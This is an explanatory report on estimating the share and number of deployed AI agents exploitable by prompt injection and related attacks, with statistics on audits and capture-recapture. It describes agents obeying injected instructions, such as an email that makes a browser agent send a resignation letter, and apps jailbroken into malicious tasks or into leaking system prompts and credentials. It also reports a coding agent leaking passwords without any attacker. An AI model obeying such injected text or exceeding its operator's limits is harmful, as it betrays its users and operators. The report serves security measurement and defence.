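# Estimating how many deployed AI agents are exploitable from incomplete audits

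## What is being counted, and what an audit leaves out

An AI agent is a deployed application in which a large language model (LLM) reads outside input and can use tools to open web pages, send email, edit files or run code on someone's behalf. Agents are a subset of LLM apps, which also include chat-only applications that can answer but not act. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An agent's operator is whoever deploys it.

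Security researchers, vendors and hired testers audit agents by attacking them and recording which attacks work. They usually report the percentage of tested agents that were exploitable. No audit directly measures how many of all deployed agents are exploitable, and the methods for estimating that number come from ecology, survey statistics and software testing.

Most of these attacks are prompt injections, in which the attacker writes text so that a model reading it will follow it as an instruction. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that this works because many applications put the developer's instructions and other people's content into one stretch of natural language, with no reliable boundary between them. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a web page, an email or a document rather than being typed by the user.

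OpenAI's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on an agent that clicks and types inside the user's own browser. An attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and, according to CyberScoop, sends the resignation instead. OpenAI's own automated attacker found this exploit during testing. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's view that such attacks may never be fully solved.

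### Exploitable by whom, to do what, in how many tries

An agent is exploitable if, on a stated date, a stated attacker with a stated goal and attacker budget can make it do what its operator forbids. The attacker budget is the number of attempts, or the amount of effort, available to the attacker. If the date, attacker, goal or budget is left unstated, "exploitable" has no definite meaning, and two competent auditors can classify the same agent differently.

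Whether an agent counts as exploitable depends on the attacker. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied job applicants who hide text in their résumés for automated screeners to read. Such an applicant controls every detail of a PDF file but cannot query the screener or see how it is built. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to improve an automated attacker that searches for exploits. A screener might resist every applicant and still be exploitable by an attacker like OpenAI's.

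An audit's result depends just as much on which attacker goals it counts. When Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey injections found on real web pages, they counted any obedience as a success, including switching a summary to German. An auditor who counted only data theft would have cleared that model on the same evidence.

Whether an audit finds an agent exploitable can depend on its budget, the number of attempts it allows. The attempt success probability is the chance that one attempt of a given attack works on a given agent. Suppose it is 1% and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An auditor who allows one attempt will therefore usually clear an agent that an auditor who allows 100 will usually break, even though neither has made a mistake.

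The date belongs in the definition because operators patch agents and replace the models inside them. An agent that was exploitable in March may be safe in April, or the other way round.

### Exploitable, attacked, harmed

People who ask how bad prompt injection is may want to know how many agents an attacker could exploit, how many attacks are occurring, or how much harm they have caused. These are separate quantities, and evidence on one is weak evidence on the others. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. This shows that those agents were exploitable, but not what share of other agents are exploitable or how many victims there have been.

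Khodayari and colleagues measured attacks. They searched 1.2 billion URLs in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. They added targeted searches in Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for reachable machines. About half of all matches passed the review, leaving 15,387 confirmed injections. Of these, 12,075 came from Common Crawl, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million URLs searched. Dividing the full 15,387 by 1.2 billion would not give a valid rate, because that total includes injections from the targeted searches, which have no comparable denominator.

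Very few of these injections would worry a security team. Thirteen tried to extract data. More than 4,000 asked AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, about 3,100 tried to unmask visiting bots, and the largest group told the model to produce junk. Google's own scan of Common Crawl likewise found mostly pranks, search manipulation and deterrence, and no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. The motive can also be hard to classify. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company sent agents prompts seeking local data, as a measure against abuse of its services, and has said it will stop.

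Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the attacks they had found work. They had 13 models summarise pages that contained 100 of the injections, in four page formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the page arrived as plain text and 0.2% when it arrived as the raw server response. But a quarter of the raw-response runs ended in an error because the input was too long for some models, and those runs are not evidence that the models resisted the attack. The 1.6% is also not the share of agents that are exploitable, because summarising is one step in what an agent does.

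Attacks are far more common in résumés. Zhang and colleagues ran a detector over 196,682 résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%. More than 90% of the flagged résumés contain no instruction, only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills in white text on a white background. The researchers found examples from as early as 2019, before screening by language models was common. They count this as "data injection", but it is not prompt injection under the definition above, since there is nothing for the model to follow. If only hidden instructions count, the total drops to roughly 140 résumés, or 0.07% of those scanned.

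It is unknown whether any of those applicants benefited, because the data don't include hiring decisions. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on defending résumé screeners, cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them cheated. The advantage collapsed when many did. An attack's success can therefore depend on how many other people are trying it, so exploitability isn't always a fixed property of an agent.

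Harm is the hardest of the three to measure. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for LLM apps. But prompt injection would have missed the top ten on raw incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a practitioner vote and one-quarter to incident data, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The data consist of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify.

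OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had not bothered yet or if victims never noticed, and the incident data are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Google thinks something like attackers not bothering explains the past, because injections used to be difficult and compromised systems often failed to carry out the malicious action reliably. It expects this to change, and Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for injection.

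Incident counts can also overstate the number of exploitable agents, because agents sometimes cause harm without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, collected the computer's variables instead and leaked live passwords. A register of harm would include that agent, even though it might pass a test for exploitability.

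### From a percentage to a number

The quantity to estimate here is the count of exploitable agents, whether or not anyone has attacked them. Call it E:

E = N × P

N is the number of agents in the target population, which is every agent the estimate is supposed to cover at a stated date. P is the prevalence, the share of those agents that the stated attacker can exploit. Audits give information about P and almost none about N, and P can fall while N rises, or the reverse. In one of hireEZ's two datasets, the share of résumés with hidden text fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025, but the estimated monthly number of such résumés rose because more people were applying. Zhang and colleagues gave no count for the other dataset because they had a rate but no total.

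Now suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 agents are in use, a public directory lists 4,000 of them, and an auditor tests 100 from the directory and breaks 30. If every break is genuine, then:

E = 30
 + exploitable agents among the 70 that survived the test
 + exploitable agents among the 3,900 listed but not tested
 + exploitable agents among the 6,000 on no list
 + the net change since the day of the test

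Multiplying 30% by 10,000 gives 3,000, which is correct only if the last four terms add up to 2,970. With no further assumptions, the audit shows only that E was between 30 and 10,000 on the day of the test, and narrowing that range requires knowledge about the gaps.

*Agents on no list.* The directory in the example is the sampling frame, the list from which an audit picks agents to test. Even a very large frame can miss most of the relevant items. In the web study, Common Crawl supplied 285 hosts with injections, and targeted searches in Censys and Shodan added 1,757 more. An agent's or flaw's capture probability is the chance that a given list, scan or auditor records it. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between several incomplete lists to estimate how many items are on none of them. Its usual problem is dependence between lists, where being on one list changes an agent's chance of being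 on another, as when two directories copy from each other.

Auditors tend to choose agents that are famous, easy to reach or suspected of weakness, so the 3,900 agents that were listed but not tested may be more or less exploitable than the tested ones. The tested agents may also resemble one another. Fifty agents that run on the same model behind the same filter provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated agents. This similarity increases the variance of an estimate by a factor called the design effect. With a design effect of 5, testing 100 agents gives an estimate only as precise as testing 20 unrelated ones.

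*Attacks that were missed.* A test's sensitivity is the chance that it flags an exploitable agent, and its specificity is the chance that it clears one that is not exploitable. The résumé study shows why sensitivity is hard to estimate. Two detectors screened 62,029 résumés, and manual checks imply that about 720 of those flagged were real cases. Zhang and colleagues then read 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no cases. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with almost 3% of the passed résumés being real cases, which would mean some 1,800 missed cases and a true total more than three times as large. They call their 1% estimate a conservative lower bound. That holds only if the missed cases outnumber the false alarms, and about one in seven of the main detector's flags was a false alarm. When testing continues for weeks, the pace of discovery is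 also informative. Analysts fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to the discovery of flaws over testing effort and use it to forecast later discoveries.

*Change since the test.* An agent can change overnight, with a new model or a newly connected MCP server, and the audit's percentage won't reflect it. Injections on web pages give an idea of how fast things change. Khodayari and colleagues took pages from an October 2025 crawl and checked them again in January 2026. About a third of the injections in visible page elements, or in hidden elements next to them in the HTML, were gone, although some sites may have shown the researchers' browser a different page. Google's scans recorded a 32% rise in malicious injections over roughly the same period, from November to February.

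### Agents, flaws and damage

So far this report has counted agents. A regulator who must notify operators or decide how many inspections to pay for needs that count. A developer deciding what to patch, or whether another month of testing is worth the money, needs the number of distinct flaws. The two counts can differ widely because one flaw in a popular MCP server may expose a thousand agents, while a badly built agent may have a dozen flaws.

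In the web study, which injection looks more widespread depends on whether pages or hosts are counted. One stock injection, which asks the model to tell a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, which asks for a fixed phrase repeated indefinitely, appears on fewer pages (1,019) but about five hundred times as many hosts (1,018). Across the whole collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, so someone writing a filter has a much shorter list to work through than someone contacting site owners.

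Neither count says which agents to fix first. For that, and for an insurer setting aside money against claims, each agent needs a weight w, such as its number of users or the damage it could do. Khodayari and colleagues point out that customer-support agents, the main targets of the rare attempts at data theft, may have access to user data and transaction systems. OWASP moved excessive agency, its term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs, from sixth place to third. If e is 1 for an exploitable agent and 0 for any other, the weighted total is

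Σ w·e = N × (P × w̄ + Cov(w, e))

where w̄ is the average weight and Cov(w, e) is the covariance between weight and exploitability across the population. Multiplying the number of exploitable agents by the average damage drops the covariance. That overstates the total if the most powerful agents are also the best defended, and understates it if operators give the widest permissions to the agents they have checked least.

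## What audits of deployed agents have found

In 2023 the developers of HouYi, an automated prompt injection tool, reported that it worked on 31 of the 36 LLM apps they tried. Auditors have since covered more than a thousand running apps and tens of thousands of published components, and have found failure rates from below 1% to about 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they sampled and what they counted as a failure.

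### Attacks on running apps

The most direct way to audit an app is to type attacks into it, as any user could. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Jailbreak* on four platforms where people publish LLM apps: OpenAI's GPT Store, ByteDance's Coze, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Poe. They collected metadata on 807,207 apps and chose the 50 most popular on each platform. Because some apps had gone offline, AgentBuilder supplied only 49, so the sample was 199 apps, about 0.025% of the total. These apps account for at least 46% of user activity on each platform, but popular apps may be more or less secure than the rest.

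The attacker in this audit is the app's own user. The researchers gave each app ordinary tasks outside its purpose, such as asking a weather app to write code. They counted an app as having broken its limits if it completed tasks from 15 or more categories, and 144 apps (72%) did. They also asked for malicious tasks in plain words, and 17 apps (8.5%) carried one out. After they reworded the malicious requests with known jailbreak techniques, which are ways of getting a model past its refusals, 178 apps (89%) carried out at least one. The researchers retried any app that refused, and it passed only if it refused all three times.

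The share of the 199 apps that is exploitable depends on the attacker's goal and skill. A user with no skill can exploit 8.5% of them, and one who can copy published jailbreaks can exploit 89%. For a company that pays for every reply and worries about strangers using its translation bot as a free general assistant, the relevant figure is 72%.

The choice of attacks also affects the results. On the GPT Store, 60% of the apps tested failed against one particular jailbreak and no other. Without that jailbreak, about 30 more apps would have passed, and the total found exploitable across all the apps tested would have been about 148, or 74%.

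The 178 counts only the apps that were jailbroken, although the paper's abstract describes it as the number that can perform tasks from more than 15 scenarios or malicious ones. On the GPT Store, 49 apps broke their limits and 46 were jailbroken, so at least three broke their limits without being jailbroken. The number of apps across all platforms that did either must therefore be at least 181.

It is also unclear how many of the 144 did anything their operators forbid. Zhang, Cui and colleagues examined 11,176 AgentBuilder apps with public instructions and found that in 43% of them the instructions set no limits on what the app may do, so answering an off-topic question would not break any rule.

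Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, ran a narrower test of whether a user could get an app to reveal its system prompt, the hidden text in which the developer tells the model how to behave. They chose 200 apps on each of six platforms, including the four above, aiming for a spread of popularity, function and category. They sent each app queries that security communities had published. Of the 1,200 apps, 1,064 (89%) leaked their prompt. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across platforms.

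An outsider doesn't know the real system prompt, and a model can make up a convincing one. Where the researchers could contact the developer, they asked whether the text was genuine. Otherwise they checked whether repeated replies matched. They sent every query ten times and treated the app as a candidate if at least seven replies were consistent, since an invented prompt would tend to change between replies. Two researchers then read the logs separately, and both had to agree. The 7-of-10 rule can miss an app that leaks only occasionally.

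An attacker who gets an app to leak its prompt has read some text but has not made the app send an email or change a file. Every leaked prompt showed how the app works, which mainly helps someone who wants to copy it. About 5% revealed workflow details, such as how the app calls its tools, which could help an attacker plan the next step. Only 1.6%, or about 17 apps, exposed credentials. One was a travel planner with the key to a mapping service written into its prompt, and in a case like that the leak is itself a security breach.

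About 52% of the leaking apps had instructions not to disclose the prompt. These roughly 550 apps, or 46% of all those tested, broke an explicit rule. The others revealed something their developers may have wanted to keep private but had not told the model to protect. A strict reading of "what its operator forbids" would about halve the headline figure, and counting only leaked credentials would reduce it to 1.4%.

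One audit counted apps that carried out a malicious request, and the other counted apps that revealed their instructions. Their nearly identical 89% figures are therefore a coincidence, and neither confirms the other.

### Audits of code

Auditors can cover far more programs by reading source code than by attacking running programs. For *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), Zha, Li and colleagues built SCAN-MCP, a tool that searches the code of MCP servers for flaws. Between April and July 2025, they collected 17,972 candidate projects from GitHub and four MCP marketplaces. They discarded dead links, duplicates and projects that offered no tools, which left 10,121 servers.

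SCAN-MCP looks for flaws in single tools and for chains of tools that are dangerous only in combination. For example, one tool may write files while another runs commands but blocks the risky ones. An attacker can use the first tool to put a blocked command in a file and the second to run that file. A language model proposes such flaws, automatic checks discard many, and the model then outlines an exploit for each of the rest and predicts its effect. Each surviving proposal is one report, and SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, including 8,422 for chains.

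To check SCAN-MCP's reports, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers, stratified by marketplace and programming language. SCAN-MCP had made 150 reports on these servers. Analysts tried the exploits in an isolated virtual machine and saw the predicted effect in 124 cases, a precision of 83%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since some of the 26 exploits that failed needed a login or a service that the analysts didn't have.

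It is tempting to multiply 27,123 by 0.83. The answer is about 22,500, more than twice the number of servers in the study, so it can't be a number of vulnerable servers. It isn't a reliable number of flaws either:

- One server can have many findings. The 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers.
- Several reports can describe the same defect. When Zha and colleagues grouped reports with matching details, 27,123 shrank to 25,511, and they don't know how many distinct defects lie behind those.
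- The precision may not carry over to large servers. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of all chain reports but none of those in the sample. The sample averaged 1.5 reports per server, against 2.7 overall.
- Precision is silent about what SCAN-MCP missed. With its filters switched off, analysts confirmed 44 more findings on the same 100 servers. Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard led to 43 confirmed findings that SCAN-MCP did not have.

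Estimating the number of vulnerable servers requires knowing how many of the 100 sampled servers had at least one confirmed finding. Nine had at least one confirmed chain, which scales up to about 900 of the 10,121 servers, with a 95% interval of roughly 500 to 1,600 that does not allow for missed flaws. The 124 findings of all kinds could come from as few as nine servers or as many as all 100. Zha and colleagues say that readers should not treat the full counts as prevalence estimates.

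Even a perfect count of vulnerable servers would not tell us how many agents are exploitable, because a published server may be running inside thousands of agents or none. The researchers worked on copies of the code and never probed a live deployment. The next section covers a July 2026 scan that did probe live MCP servers.

The same problem affects audits of skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that give an agent a new ability. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025. The researchers' detector found at least one of 14 risky patterns in 26.1% of them. But the researchers use "vulnerability" for deliberate malware, careless code and anything that could enable harm, and the detector can't reliably tell these apart. For example, a skill counts as vulnerable if it doesn't specify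 which version of a library to download. Only 5.2% of skills had a pattern that the researchers rate as high severity and strongly suggesting malicious intent.

The detector's errors affect the estimate much less than the breadth of that definition does. On hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of its detections were right, and it caught 82.5% of the real cases. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the corrected share is 26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825, or about 27.4%. Missing data could matter more than detector errors, because the researchers had to leave out 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and marketplaces or users may have removed malicious skills more often than others.

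Scanners also differ in which skills they flag. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills and found that marketplaces' own security checks flag 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The marketplaces host different skills, which could explain some of this variation, so the researchers also compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, or 31%, but all five flagged only 33, or 0.12%. An auditor could report either figure as the share of malicious skills, depending on how many scanners must flag a skill for it to count.

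Holzbauer and colleagues think most of these alarms are false. They took a random sample of skills that two scanners had both rated as risky, and checked whether the surrounding GitHub project explained the behaviour. For example, a skill that attacks websites is less alarming inside a project for security testers. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious. That percentage is a share of the flagged cases sampled, though the abstract can give the impression that it applies to all skills.

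The evidence for this low figure is limited. Two reviewers read 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign, but at 95% confidence a sample that small is compatible with up to about 15% of flagged repositories being malicious. A capable attacker could also build a project that makes a malicious skill look normal. The check leaves out ClawHub because skills there have no GitHub project to compare them with.

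One of the best-known attacks took place on ClawHub, a skill registry. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, cites Cisco's March 2026 statement that a single campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills there, about 20% of the registry. Those figures imply a registry of around 4,000 skills, but Holzbauer and colleagues report 18,412 on 9 March, which would make 800 skills about 4%. The 20% figure probably dates from when the registry was much smaller.

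### Scores from documents

In June 2026, Tech Times reported in the headline of *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) that only 11% of agents survive a single hostile document. The article drew on Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), which described an assessment of 100 agents. The original source is *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, a report from the security company Adversa AI by Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026). The 11% in that report has a different meaning from the one in the Tech Times headline.

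The report covers 100 commercial and publicly available agents, chosen to span ten classes of product. It scores each agent's default setup from public evidence, including documentation, open code, published research and known vulnerabilities. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* gives the scales as 1 to 10 for attack surface and 0 to 15 for defence. The 11% are the agents that score at least 5 for attack surface and at least 7 for defence, which means they have both broad capabilities and adequate defences.

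Another 33% also reach a defence score of 7 but have a smaller attack surface, so 44% of the agents are adequately defended by the report's own threshold. Reading the 11% as a survival rate is misleading, because the figure would rise to 44% if vendors connected those 33 agents to more outside data and tools without changing their defences, even though this would make the agents easier to attack.

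The scores also depend on how much outsiders know. A defence that appears only in the vendor's documentation can earn at most two points out of three, and one with no evidence earns none. A low defence score can therefore mean that the defences are weak or that the vendor discloses little. Published attacks raise an agent's attack-surface score, so agents that researchers have studied closely look worse than ones they have ignored. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge this and advise buyers to treat an absence of published attacks as a sign that nobody has looked for them.

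The "single hostile document" comes from another finding. Adversa AI reports that 98% of the agents combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through a planted document, and must also get the agent to obey it. Neither the 11% nor the 98% comes from planting a document and watching what the agent did.

### Scans of the internet

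OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own machines. It normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but many owners have made it reachable from the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 such instances in early 2026. The company considered 63% vulnerable and 12,812 (32%) open to remote code execution, which would let an attacker run programs on the host machine. An attacker can exploit these conventional software flaws without prompt injection.

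SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that 35.4% of observed deployments were flagged as vulnerable to remote code execution. That matches the counts in HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet*, which gives 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 internet addresses. By August, *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, was citing more than 500,000 exposed instances and more than 15,000 exploitable ones, which works out to 3%. That 3% is probably not a measured rate, because the number of exploitable instances barely changed while the denominator grew more than tenfold, and it is doubtful that anyone checked all 500,000 for the flaws.

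Counts of exposed instances are also hard to compare. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* reports that the scanning service Censys found 21,639 on 31 January by looking for certain page titles, and that most still required a login token. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that Censys found 63,070 on 31 March with a different method, which examines how the application responds. The March count is nearly three times the January one, but CyberDesserts says exposure had fallen sharply since a peak in February.

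All of these scans miss instances whose owners followed the instructions. They can't detect instances that accept only local connections, and Cloudflare can shield others. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* notes that there are no authoritative public figures for how many instances sit behind Cloudflare. The 35% therefore applies only to exposed instances, and the rate among all OpenClaw agents could be far lower.

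### What the percentages can be compared on

| Audit | Items and how chosen | Method | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Cui and colleagues | 199 apps, the most popular on four platforms | Requests typed by a user | At least one malicious task carried out | 8.5% asked plainly, 89% with jailbreaks |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 apps, 200 from each of six platforms | Published queries, ten times each | System prompt revealed | 89% |
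| Zha and colleagues | 150 reports on 100 MCP servers, a stratified random sample | Code analysis, then exploits in a sandbox | Predicted effect seen | 83% of reports |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills from two marketplaces | Automated analysis | At least one of 14 risky patterns | 26% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 27,111 skills that all five scanners had checked | Five scanners | Flagged by any scanner, or by all | 31%, or 0.12% |
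| Neelou and colleagues | 100 agents, chosen to cover ten classes | Scores from public evidence | Large attack surface and adequate defence | 11% |
| SecurityScorecard | OpenClaw instances exposed to the internet | Internet scan | Flagged for remote code execution | 35% |

Percentages from the same audit can be compared when the attack and the rule for success stay the same. The difference between 81% and 93.5% across the platforms Yang and colleagues tested is too large to be chance, but it may partly reflect which apps they picked on each platform. Tools can be compared when they examine the same items. On the 100 sampled MCP servers, analysts confirmed 83% of SCAN-MCP's reports and 19% of those from the rule-based scanner Semgrep.

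Most comparisons between rows of the table aren't valid, even where the numbers are similar. The apps, attacks and goals all differ between HouYi and the two later audits that reported 89%, so HouYi's similar rate of 86% (31 of 36) isn't evidence that apps have stayed equally insecure since 2023.

The rate also depends on whether skills, repositories or agents are counted. On Skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners had flagged 19% of skills, but 46% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill because many repositories hold several skills. An agent with ten skills installed has ten chances to include a bad one, so the share of affected agents could be well above the share of bad skills. It could also be well below that share if hardly anyone installs the bad ones.

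A percentage can serve as P in E = N × P only if it was measured on whole agents and against the attacker in question. The two audits that attacked whole apps used the app's own user as the attacker, and some of those apps can only chat. None of these audits measured how many deployed agents could be hijacked by an email in their owner's inbox, which is a different attack. The closest evidence is a side experiment in which Zhang, Cui and colleagues inserted misleading content into 2,790 test cases. The content led six open models to wrong answers in 24% to 36% of cases, but the models lacked the tools and defences of a deployed agent.

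## Counting agents from lists that overlap

Nobody keeps a complete register of deployed agents, so estimating N, the size of the target population, means applying capture-recapture to incomplete lists. Ecologists first used the method to count animals, and other researchers have since used it to count drug users and people killed in wars.

### The two-list estimate

Suppose list 1 has n₁ agents, list 2 has n₂, and m agents are on both. If being on list 1 makes no difference to an agent's chance of being on list 2, then list 2 should contain about the same share of list 1 as it does of the whole population:

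m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N

Solving for N gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one directory lists 200 agents, another lists 150, and 60 are in both. The second directory has 30% of the agents in the first, so it presumably has 30% of all agents, which makes the total, N, 150 / 0.3 = 500. The two directories list 290 different agents, so an estimated 210 are in neither.

Because m is in the denominator, the estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it is infinite when there is no overlap at all. Chapman's correction fixes most of this:

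N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

If two lists of nine agents have one agent in common, the correction lowers the estimate from 81 to 49. With large overlaps it changes almost nothing. The variance of Chapman's estimate is approximately

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

and the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that is a 95% interval.

All of this depends on four assumptions:

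- The population is closed, so no agent appears or disappears between one list and the other. If agents are both arriving and leaving, the estimate is too high.
- On a given list, every agent has the same capture probability.
- The lists are independent.
- Matching is exact. A missed match lowers m and makes the estimate too high, and a false match does the opposite.

### 507 servers, or 21,000

A scan of live MCP servers in July 2026 shows how badly the estimate can fail. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) collected candidate addresses from eleven sources: a log of web certificates, two sites where developers publish code, two package registries, three directories of MCP servers and three services that scan the internet. A program then sent each candidate the handshake that opens every MCP session and counted a server as confirmed if it answered correctly. Padilla ran the scan four times,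 three days apart, and confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers. The first run, a calibration pass, used fewer sources.

Padilla does not make a capture-recapture estimate, but the last two runs can serve as two lists. They have 271 servers in common, so

N = 464 × 296 / 271 ≈ 507

Chapman's version also gives 507, with a 95% interval of about 495 to 518. This estimate is too low despite the narrow interval, since the four runs together found 640 different servers. A search of the scanning service Censys in May had listed about 21,000.

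The estimate came out low because both runs used the same program and the same sources. If a server appears in none of those sources, or the program can't recognise it, its capture probability is zero in both runs. Such servers add nothing to n₁, n₂ or m, so the formula gives the same answer however many of them exist. About 92% of the servers in run 4 had also been in run 3, which mostly shows that a repeated search finds the same servers. That overlap would suggest near-complete coverage if the runs were independent.

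The search could miss servers because the program took at most 500 results from each Censys query and did not confirm servers that answered the handshake with an authentication error. Padilla also mentions servers on unusual ports or with self-signed certificates as possible omissions, and describes the 640 as a lower bound.

Even within this one search, the estimate depends on which runs are paired. Runs 3 and 4 together found 489 different servers, so 151 of the 640 appeared only in runs 1 and 2. Runs 1 and 2 found at most 212 servers, so at most 61 of those appeared again in runs 3 and 4. Treating runs 1 and 2 as one list and runs 3 and 4 as the other gives an estimate of at least 212 × 489 / 61, or about 1,700 servers. Some of the 151 had probably shut down before the later runs, which may have inflated the estimate.

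Other searches have found far more. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, queried two scanning services, FOFA and Shodan, and confirmed 7,973 live servers among 28,715 candidates. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) reported the largest count in *Ads for Agents*, a study of advertising in MCP servers. They probed 332,130 remote addresses on 12 November and found that 101,363 completed the handshake without credentials and another 159,724 required them. MCP may have grown a great deal between July and November, but growth can't explain why 507 is so far below the 7,973 servers reported in May, before Padilla's scan.

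These are all counts of servers, not agents, and the two don't correspond one to one. Researchers count servers because servers respond to a standard handshake, and most agents have no equivalent.

Padilla also tested the servers for security flaws, running a set of 34 test modules on 414 of the 640. The others rejected the probes, gave malformed replies or had gone offline. The tests and a manual review led to 68 security advisories, 19 of them public when the paper appeared. One server put users' search text straight into a database query. Another could be made to contact the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials.

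Padilla does not report how many servers the 68 advisories cover, so dividing 68 by 414 does not give a prevalence. The automated modules flagged 38 servers for command injection and 47 for poisoned tool descriptions, but Padilla has not yet measured the modules' error rates. Of the audited servers, 91.8% lack the login standard OAuth, but they are not necessarily open to anyone, since a server can use other credentials. In run 3, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools with no credential. The attacker in these tests connects directly to the server. Padilla left out attacks in which a document or web page hijacks the agent.

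### What dependence does to the estimate

Capture probabilities usually vary between agents. Write p₁ and p₂ for an agent's chances of being on list 1 and list 2, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ for the averages over all agents. With large lists, the two-list formula gives approximately

N × p̄₁p̄₂ / (p̄₁p̄₂ + Cov(p₁, p₂))

If the agents that are easy to find on one list are also easy to find on the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. This is the usual case, because a popular agent with a public website gets onto every list. In the July scan, an extreme example, the formula gives 507 if the true number of servers was 21,000 and the program could reach only about 2.4% of them.

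Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded 332,130 servers that only run remotely, 151,497 available only as packages that people run on their own machines, and 21,129 available both ways. Treating remote servers and packages as two lists gives an estimate of about 2.9 million servers, nearly six times the number recorded. But most developers probably choose one way of distributing a server, which would keep the overlap small even if few servers were missing from both lists. The overlap may also be undercounted because some packages were not linked to the remote servers built from them.

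In this formula, the covariance is zero if every agent has the same chance of being on list 1, however skewed list 2 is. One random list is therefore enough, provided that being on it doesn't affect an agent's chance of being on the other.

Analysts who can't get a random list can put a limit on the dependence instead. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, do this with the odds ratio (OR), which is the odds of being on list 2 for an item on list 1, divided by the same odds for an item not on list 1. An OR of 1 means independence. For two lists,

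N = items seen + OR × (items only on list 1) × (items only on list 2) / (items on both)

Run 3 found 193 servers that run 4 did not, and run 4 found 25 that run 3 did not, so for the July scan

N = 489 + 17.8 × OR

An OR of 1 gives 507 again. An estimate of 640 requires an OR of about 8.5, and an estimate of 21,000 requires about 1,150. An analyst who considered an OR range of 1 to 10 generous would have reported between 507 and 667 servers. The method gives a trustworthy range only if the analyst sets the limits on the OR from knowledge of how the lists were made, and here that knowledge should have ruled out using the two runs at all.

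### Three or more lists

With three lists, analysts can estimate some of the dependence from the data. Each agent has a pattern such as 101, meaning that it is on lists 1 and 3 but not on list 2. There are eight patterns, and the lists supply counts for seven of them. The missing count is the number of agents with pattern 000. A log-linear model describes the expected number of agents with each pattern:

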